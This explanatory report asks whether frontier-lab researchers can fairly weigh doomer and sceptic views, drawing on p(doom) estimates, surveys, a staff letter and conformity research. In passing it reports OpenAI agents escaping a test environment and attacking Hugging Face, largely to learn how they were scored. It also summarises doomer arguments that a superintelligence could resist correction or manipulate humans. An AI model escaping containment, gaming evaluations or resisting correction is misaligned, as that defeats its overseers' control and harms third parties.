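# Can researchers at frontier AI labs fairly weigh the views of AI doomers and sceptics?

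## The two disputes and what a fair judgement would require

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their staff think the technology could cause human extinction, and others think this very unlikely. Governments, journalists and investors rely on what both groups tell them, because the labs have most of the first-hand knowledge of what the newest systems do. It therefore matters whether researchers at these labs can weigh a view they do not share.

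Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at ten percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. He gave it in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Asked why he stays, Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. The BBC spoke to sceptics who had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and some of them answered the latest extinction warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's Albanian retelling, *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*. So the same few companies have employed people who treat the danger as the reason for their job and people who treat it as a joke.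 If one side were right, could the other tell?

The warnings came from Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), a stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.

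### Two questions inside one number

A p(doom) runs together two disputes. One is about whether very capable AI is coming soon. The other is about whether it would be deadly once it existed. Leaving aside disasters that weaker systems might cause, the arithmetic is

p(doom by some date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(disaster, given superintelligence).

Hubinger's estimate fits this form well, since he says that present models pose little risk and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. But two researchers can both arrive at about 10% while disagreeing about both questions. One might give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this decade and a 50% chance of disaster for humanity if it does, while the other puts those chances at 90% and 11%. Two people can also look like a doomer and a sceptic while agreeing entirely about the danger.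 If both put the danger from superintelligence at 50%, but one gives it a 90% chance of arriving in time and the other 10%, they will report 45% and 5%.

Speakers also give odds for different events and time spans. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives a 10–20% chance of extinction over three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a wider category. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while in ordinary life almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. Some researchers may give a figure when asked without having a settled belief that it measures.

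Evidence on one dispute often has little bearing on the other. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to doubt the engineer's sense of timing, and perhaps similar forecasts now, but it isn't evidence about what such a system would do. Likewise, the steep gains in autonomy and hacking ability over the past year are evidence against people who doubted that the systems would get this far, but they don't show that a much stronger system would turn on anyone.

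### Doomers, risk sceptics and capability sceptics

"Doomer" is a common and often dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause extinction or something comparable. This report uses it neutrally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the position in its purest form and defend it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, roughly, that developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and that training leaves it with dispositions that nobody chose or can fully understand. These will only approximately match what the developers wanted. Developers can notice and fix the mismatch in a weak system, but a superintelligence could foresee the attempt and prevent it, and people would not survive its pursuit of most of the goals it might have. Engineers normally learn from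 failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of this kind to learn from it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares means extinction literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath", and calls it the most likely outcome.

Some people who work on AI alignment support the premise about training. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, says that current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the tentative plan is to build AI that aligns its successors better than humans can align today's systems (reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*). The argument is weaker in its step from a badly aligned system to human extinction.

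Risk sceptics dispute that step. They accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it will cause extinction. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, made one of their main arguments when he told the BBC that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. This is a good objection to Soares but a much weaker one to Hubinger, whose 10% estimate doesn't depend on inevitability. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects more specifically to a popular doom scenario in which an AI system designs a lethal virus. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He argues that sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, that one misplaced piece ruins the result, and that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. Scripps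 News also reports the doomers' replies. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work, given how many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares expects that it could use an automated laboratory instead. The main disagreement is over how far intelligence can substitute for materials, time and failed experiments, and neither side can demonstrate its answer on a system that does not exist yet.

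Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the doom claim. She says scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they take on the character of religious arguments. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how much weight to give arguments that haven't been tested. Some researchers will act on a long abstract argument if they cannot find a flaw in it. Others think such arguments have a poor record and give them almost no weight until an experiment supports them. Many in the second group have never seriously considered extinction, rather than having considered it and judged it improbable. They may still worry a good deal about AI. One researcher quoted in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* does not fear a rogue superintelligence but is very worried about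 what people do with far more "stupid" AI.

Capability sceptics contest the earlier question, doubting that present methods will soon produce AI far beyond human ability. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, is probably the best known of them. He argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from text and so never acquire the working model of the physical world that planning requires. He concludes that making them bigger will not take them to human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. They argue that institutions will take decades to absorb it, whatever the laboratory results, and that this leaves time to adapt.

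TechCentral.ie's column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes a cruder version of the argument, that a language model "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". This version has been harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them. The column calls this a simulation of thought, helped by poor IT security. That may be right, but the victim of an attack has little reason to care whether the attacker's reasoning was genuine. The attack doesn't refute LeCun's claim, which is about how far the methods will get. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues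 that an AI system becomes very dangerous once it surpasses humans in enough respects, even if not in all.

A lab researcher can be tempted to treat any of these people unfairly, for different reasons. A researcher who agrees with the doomers has to explain why he or she works at the lab. The usual explanation is the race argument, the claim that a careful lab should build dangerous AI because a less careful one would otherwise get there first. Capability sceptics are awkward because, if they are right, the product will disappoint and the work matters less than it seemed. A worried researcher, meaning a lab employee who takes extinction risk seriously at whatever odds, may find it easier to assume that risk sceptics have not thought about the matter than to answer Xing. The most comfortable belief for a lab employee is probably that AI will be enormously powerful, that the danger is real,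 and that his or her own lab is the right one to handle it. This belief may be true, but it needs the closest scrutiny because it is so comfortable.

### Conflict of interest and motivated reasoning

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) quote the standard definition of a conflict of interest, which comes from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to make this judgement less reliable than it would normally be. The interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation". Having a conflict does not imply acting on it.

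Both parts of the definition matter for lab researchers. A researcher who owns shares in the lab has no conflict of interest in this sense when thinking privately about extinction, but does have one when advising a government or assuring the public in a signed report that a model is safe enough to release. Loyalty and emotion count as well as money, so friendships within the team are an interest, and so is a reputation built on ten years of warnings. Outside critics such as Soares therefore also meet the definition whenever the public relies on them.

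Bosten and Kleinberg use a cruder measure. In a review of 58,687 papers on language technology, they counted a conflict wherever at least one author had a company affiliation. They found conflicts in 27.65% of papers overall and in more than a third of those from 2024. By that measure everyone at a frontier lab has a conflict, so the label does not distinguish between them. Bosten and Kleinberg did not check whether the company-affiliated papers reached different conclusions, but they cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies without industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. That is a large effect, but it is less obvious which p(doom) an AI company should want from its staff than which result a sponsor would want from a nutrition study.

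Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by a laxer standard when it favours the conclusion one wants. A conflict of interest may or may not produce it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich said that people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Almost any claim passes the first test and hardly any passes the second. People usually don't notice they are doing this, because they really are looking at evidence at each step. An outsider can see a conflict of interest by reading a contract, but can detect motivated reasoning only from how someone treats a run of cases. The wanted conclusion need not be pleasant, since a person who has given up a career over a danger has reason to want the danger to be real.

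### Why a convenient belief may still be true

Many people responded to Hubinger and Coxon by pointing to a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Coxon insisted that it was not a stunt. Critics have long said much the same about the executives' warnings, or called them a bid for regulation that favours the market leaders, as Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

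Even if Hall is right, it does not follow that AI is safe. Whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on how it works and what it can reach, not on the motives of the person who raised the question. Besides, every position has a possible motive. Warnings advertise the product's power, reassurance protects its sales, and a sceptical columnist has readers who enjoy seeing the industry deflated. If a motive were enough to refute a belief, all three positions would be false. They cannot all be false, because superintelligence either comes soon or does not, and it is either deadly or not.

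A motive does affect how much a statement is worth as testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If he thinks lab employees would be three times as likely to give the warning if the danger were real as if it were not, hearing it moves him to 3 to 9, or 25%. If he then learns that the warning was pure marketing and that they would have given it either way, the ratio drops to one and he goes back to 10%. He has no reason to go to zero, as people who say "they are only selling something" tend to do.

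The discount also depends on whether outsiders can check the claim. Anyone can check Xing's argument about assembling a virus, so it keeps its full weight whoever makes it. Outsiders can't check Marks's remark, in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", or Coxon's claim that executives who sound calm in the press confess their fear in private, so both lose a lot of weight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to see this. When her interviewer brought up marketing, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

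### Four tests of fair weighing

Nobody can look into a researcher's head, so any test of fairness has to work on what he or she says and does.

A researcher passes the restatement test by putting the opposing case in terms that its holders accept. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Some of those people would surely answer that they had understood the argument and found a step missing, so Coxon's sentence fails the test, as does "Lol". Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years, gave the BBC a better explanation of the mockery: people in the industry have discussed the idea for years and did not just discover it. Passing the test shows only that a researcher understands the other side's argument, and the researcher may still give it no weight.

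The same-standard test therefore compares how a person treats welcome and unwelcome evidence. A doomer who counts the Hugging Face attack as a sign of what is coming should be able to say what behaviour by the agents in that test would have been reassuring. Khlaaf's demand that claims be open to disproof is fair, and it applies equally to the untested claim that a lab will stay in control of a superintelligence. This is the most direct of the four tests, but also the hardest to apply because it requires a record of several judgements by the same person.

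The prediction test is whether knowing someone's employer would have been enough to predict their conclusion. If so, the arguments may have had little influence on it. Coxon's contrast between an unconcerned OpenAI and a worried Anthropic suggests that opinion follows the employer to some degree, but there are exceptions. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reproduces the post). The test works better on groups than on individuals, because a person may have reached a view carefully and then chosen the company that shares it. This is a selection effect, a difference in a group's opinions that comes from who joins and who leaves.

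The last test is whether the researcher will act on the conclusion, or state it when doing so could harm them. Coxon gave up his job. Nanda has named the condition under which he would give up his, which is some evidence, though he also judges whether the condition holds. Weeks before his employer's share sale, Hubinger said that the company had no plan. This was less risky than it looks, because half his audience took it for advertising. Speaking out also becomes less risky as more people do it, and by then more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing the work down.

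Making a sacrifice for a view is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong. The test is also lopsided, because a frightened researcher can resign in front of a hundred million readers, while a risk sceptic who thinks things will go fine has nothing comparable to give up. The sceptic can voice that view under their own name to frightened colleagues, but an outsider will rarely hear about it.

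## Hiring, leaving and the influence of colleagues

If Coxon's contrast between a worried Anthropic and an unconcerned OpenAI is accurate, the likely explanations are that worried people choose Anthropic and avoid OpenAI, or that staff at each company persuade one another of its prevailing view. Either would be a reason to give less weight to agreement among a lab's employees. It is hard to tell which is happening because there is little good evidence of what employees believe.

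Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier labs. There are surveys of AI researchers in general, a letter that many lab employees signed, and estimates that individuals have volunteered, which vary widely. Besides Hubinger's "more than 10%", *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives about 50% for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years for Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving named no time span, and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Sceptics seldom volunteer a number, so these estimates are almost no guide to what the typical employee thinks.

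### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has run the longest series of surveys. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, invites everyone she can reach who has published at certain leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had no special reason to accept. Grace also pays respondents to encourage people with no strong feelings to take part. Since 2022 she has asked how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". She also asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

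| Year of survey | Answers analysed | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Grace's team ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The report gives a mean answer of 18.2% across all versions of the extinction question. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

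The median doubled in a year, but opinion may have moved less than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given 10% or more. A fairly small shift in opinion can therefore move the median from one round number to the next. The response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%. All these answers were given a year and a half before the Hugging Face attack.

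Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in these surveys, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds people to survey. The closest thing to a breakdown by employer is from 2023, when the median was at least 5% in both industry and universities. But "industry" includes anyone at a bank or a chip maker who publishes papers, so this comparison can't show whether researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic differ from each other or from everyone else.

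Several researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions come from a doomer's perspective and that some ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. This is a good objection to the questions that contain that assumption, but the main extinction question doesn't contain it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because nobody had specified how the extinction would come about. His objection is harder to answer, since one respondent may be thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus and another of a rogue superintelligence when both answer 10%. AI Impacts concedes that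 it can't say how much of the figure is literal extinction and how much is "disempowerment", and that there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low.

The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave a group examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction came out nearly a million times lower than usual. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, rather than 5%. That seems right, but a belief that moves so far when the examples change cannot be very firm. Answers about timing shift too. When Grace's team asked when every occupation, rather than every task, could be automated, the date of even odds went from 2042 to 2098.

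To check whether worried people were more likely to answer, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was also 5%, which is strong evidence that a group of committed doomers did not produce the result. But it also makes the result less useful as expert opinion. If people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what a careful person writes to mean "I can't rule it out". Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought at least doesn't seem to reduce the worry.

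Someone with a high p(doom) may still worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the latest round of Grace's survey, 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted disinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In Grace's survey, 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% if it developed more slowly. A lab employee who gives a p(doom) of 10% could be in either group.

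The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys fewer people in more depth. Its standing panel of experts has answered repeated rounds of questions since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. AI Impacts asks for about 15 minutes. The institute also puts the questions to "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and later checks everyone's answers against what happened. In spring 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, an outcome that is easier to measure than disempowerment. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article, sums up the outlook as "probably not", with odds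 that remain worryingly high. An earlier tournament by the institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

The panel isn't a sample of lab staff either, but Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. This is a disagreement about what is coming, the first of the two disputes inside a p(doom). Whether lab employees agree with their leaders is unknown.

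A newer poll has the same limitation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The poll is recent, which matters a lot after this summer, but it is very small and did not target lab staff.

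### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter that more than 1,300 employees eventually signed, is the closest thing to a joint statement by lab staff. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signers wanted an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, meaning AI development done by AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

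akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. To turn these counts into shares one would need to know how many people could have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies that don't have to publish staff numbers, and Google's published total includes everyone from advertising sales to maps. A weaker conclusion is possible without them. Unless Anthropic has more than 1.6 times as many employees as OpenAI, a larger share of its staff signed. This fits Coxon's contrast between the two companies.

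Signing the letter was mostly not an act of dissent, which makes it weaker evidence. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei signed and that Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter the day it appeared. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. Google gave only a general statement about its commitment to safety. A Google employee's signature may therefore be better evidence of personal opinion than that of an Anthropic employee, whose chief executive also signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names from the public, so some of them evidently saw a risk in signing a letter that their own bosses supported.

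Signers also disagreed with one another. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he would rather have a plan than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for wording that let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. He also takes the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified", but the wording he praises makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer thinks about extinction, because the organisers avoided that question.

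The letter is a better measure of views on how fast AI will progress than of views on its risks. Someone who thought that AI was decades from automating its own research would have little reason to sign, while a risk sceptic who expected rapid progress could sign as a precaution. More than a thousand signatures therefore show that many people at the labs take fast progress seriously, but not how many expect AI to kill anyone. The missing signatures show even less, since people may have been too busy to sign or wanted something much stronger.

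### Who joins and who leaves

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes how a company can end up with fewer worried researchers than one might expect. He writes that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join OpenAI. Among those who do join, the people who care the most about it often become very stressed, which is a large part of why they leave. He says most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. He knows of only one person who arguably lost their job for acting on beliefs about extinction, and he calls the circumstances complicated.

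Gao argues that nobody has to plan this. OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year he has been there, and a company growing that fast cannot insist that every recruit share its founders' concerns. One critic replied that if a company signals its priorities so strongly that worried people don't apply, it has in effect filtered them out. They disagree about blame, but the effect on the staff's average opinion is the same either way.

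The effect can be large. Take a lab with 100 researchers, of whom 50 are worried. Each year 20% of the worried researchers leave and 10% of the others do. The lab replaces everyone who goes, and a quarter of the replacements are worried. In the first year 10 worried researchers and 5 others leave, and 3.75 of the 15 recruits are worried, which leaves 43.75. If W is the number of worried researchers in one year, the number in the next is

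0.8W + 0.25 × (0.2W + 0.1(100 − W)) = 0.825W + 2.5.

The worried share falls from a half to 38.6% after two years and 34.3% after three, though nobody has changed their mind. If nothing else happens, it continues towards 14%, which is lower than the share among recruits because worried recruits also leave sooner. Hiring accounts for somewhat more of the fall than leaving does in this example. If everyone left at the same 15% a year, the worried share would still fall to about 40% after three years. If the two groups left at their different rates but half the recruits were worried, it would fall to about 44%.

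Growth speeds up this change. If the same lab doubles to 200 researchers in the first year, 85 of the original staff remain and 115 people are new. If a quarter of the new people are worried, the worried share falls to 34% in one year instead of three. Growth is probably the most important part of Gao's account, because a company that doubles every year consists mostly of people it hired in the last two years.

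If the labels are swapped, the example describes a lab that attracts worried people. If three quarters of its recruits are worried and the unworried ones leave twice as fast, the worried share rises from 50% to about 66% in three years. An outsider who saw that 34% of staff were worried at the first lab and 66% at the second might conclude that the second lab's staff had learned something alarming, even though hiring and departures alone could produce the difference.

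Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety. Some people worried about AI have encouraged the sorting in online discussions. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a thread about one of OpenAI's founders, one commenter suggests sending talented people to Anthropic even if they end up in teams unrelated to safety. Another objects that sending people to win a race is how OpenAI got started, and that it will encourage Anthropic to cut corners.

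Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday scenarios science fiction and suspects that they tempt frontier labs because they help to recruit "certain types of folks" (CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). This is plausible for Anthropic, where believing in the danger is a reason to apply. It is less plausible for OpenAI if Gao is right that people who believe in the danger refuse to work there, though the idea of working on something so powerful presumably attracts some recruits.

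Selection is also too easy an explanation, because it can be adjusted to fit contrary evidence. If a company has no rule against hiring worried people, one can say that it filters them out through "culture fit". If the interviews look fair, one can say that the applicants were already unrepresentative. Testing the explanation would require recording what employees believe when they join and when they leave, and comparing this with how their views change in between. The labs could collect such records, but none appears to have published any.

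*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Samuel Marks's claim that more senior employees at AI developers are more concerned. He was speaking in a personal capacity and about developers generally, though he presumably knows Anthropic best. Senior people may worry more because they see more of their company's plans and results, but the pattern could also come from selection, since seniority partly reflects when someone joined. Suppose that nine in ten of a lab's early employees were worried, that only four in ten of its later recruits are, and that the early employees now hold most of the senior posts. Concern will then rise with rank even if nobody has learned anything since joining. Comparing junior and senior people who joined in the same year would separate the two explanations.

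The claim also fits Gao's OpenAI. The company's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the July letter, but Coxon says many of the staff have not taken in what is at stake. The leaders of a large company can easily be alarmed while its workforce is relaxed, because most of the staff, unlike the leaders, came for a job rather than for the mission.

### Conformity and deference

Colleagues may also change what someone believes, or at least what they are willing to say. The best-known evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. He put one student in a group with several others who were secretly working for him. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who did the task alone almost never got it wrong. On 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The students went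 along with them about 37% of the time on those rounds, and roughly three quarters did so at least once. When a single helper gave the right answer, students conformed only about a quarter as often.

Some of the students told Asch afterwards that they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. Others had started to think that something was wrong with their eyes. A lab researcher who agrees with colleagues only to avoid standing out still has an independent opinion and might give it in private. One who has come to doubt their own judgment has lost that opinion, and would sincerely report the group's view in any survey.

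Researchers at a lab are forecasting the future among friends, which is very different from judging the length of lines among strangers. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 133 experiments like Asch's, from 17 countries, found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It also found more conformity when the right answer was less clear and when the majority weren't outsiders to the subject's group. Both conditions hold at a frontier lab, where no one can look up the probability of extinction and the majority are people the researcher respects and eats lunch with. More recently, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students and found conformity of about 33%. Paying for correct answers reduced this only to about 25%, and the students conformed at least as much when asked for a political opinion. These experiments show that pressure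 to conform is common, but none involved AI researchers, so they don't show how strong it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Researchers also defer to colleagues, often reasonably. An engineer who trains models all day has no time to work through the arguments about superintelligence and may trust the alignment team to have done it. But outsiders then make a mistake if they count the engineer as another expert. Take again someone who gives the danger odds of 1 to 9, and suppose that a lab researcher who judges independently is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real than if it isn't. Five alarmed researchers who reached their views separately should move this person to 32 to 9, or 78%. If four of them are repeating the first, the right answer is 2 to 9, or 18%. Outsiders hear the same view from five people in both cases, so they can't tell from that which answer is right.

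People at some labs may also not try to settle the disagreement. A reader asked Gao how colleagues who work together every day and see the same evidence could disagree so widely without wanting to settle it, and whether the subject was taboo. Gao thought this could happen without a taboo. For most people a job is just a job, and they also care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. One objection is that drones will not kill the employee's family, whereas some of Gao's colleagues think AI might. But people live with many frightening possibilities without arguing about them at work, and two researchers can improve a training run without agreeing on what it will lead to.

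This kind of silence can also mislead people inside the labs. A mildly worried researcher sees colleagues working as usual and concludes that they have thought about the risks and are calm, while they may be concluding the same about the researcher. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter because of this sort of problem. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The first few signatures worked like the one helper in Asch's experiment who gave the right answer, which made it easier for participants to disagree with the group.

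Colleagues can also push researchers towards alarm. Coxon told WIRED that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* repeats his account). In such a place, capability sceptics are in the uncomfortable position, because anyone who said that progress might stall for ten years would be questioning the urgency of everyone's work and the reason many of them give for working there at all. At OpenAI, if Gao and Coxon describe it accurately, a researcher who kept bringing up extinction might be the awkward one. This evidence comes from two insiders, one of whom has left in protest, and people also use phrases like "crunch time" loosely. But it would explain how employees at both companies could be confident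 in their views without ever having had to defend them against a colleague.

The Delphi method is a standard way to reduce this pressure in expert surveys. People rate each question anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. In late 2025 a group based at MIT used this method with 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, at a million deaths, for example, or $100 billion in losses. The experts didn't converge, which suggests that people can read one another's arguments anonymously and still disagree. When the experts named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

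### Knowledge that stays with one person

Even a group without any pressure to agree can judge badly if its members talk mainly about what they all know already. In a 1985 study, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly better on the full information, and 83% of groups chose him when every member had read all of it. In other groups, each member knew only some of his good points, while everyone knew the good points of a rival. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the four members together still had everything they needed.

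Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. Members also arrive with a preference based on the shared facts, and they become surer of it when others repeat those facts. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

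Frontier labs restrict information internally for security and commercial reasons. One person may have seen a model behave strangely in a test, another may know that a safeguard is late, and a third may know that an alarming result from last year turned out to be a bug. The first two facts favour the doomers and the third favours the sceptics, but colleagues are less likely to discuss any of these than an essay everybody has read. So a lab's shared opinion about extinction may rest largely on public arguments, even though its staff hold a good deal of private evidence.

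### What insiders may know that others do not

Someone at a lab could fairly object that there is a simpler explanation. People at frontier labs may be alarmed because they have seen the newest models and outsiders have not, and we don't usually attribute agreement to conformity when ten doctors make the same diagnosis.

The objection has some merit. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a pre-release system more capable than OpenAI's public ones, so some employees knew about it before the public did. Nolan reports that in September OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. An employee who has watched such a system work for weeks has evidence that Dietterich or Xing lacks, and an outsider who dismisses the employee's alarm as groupthink may be ignoring that evidence.

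However, insiders' advantage is mostly in judging how fast AI is improving. To predict what a superintelligence would do, they have to make the same difficult extrapolation from weaker systems as Soares and the risk sceptics, though having seen more examples helps.

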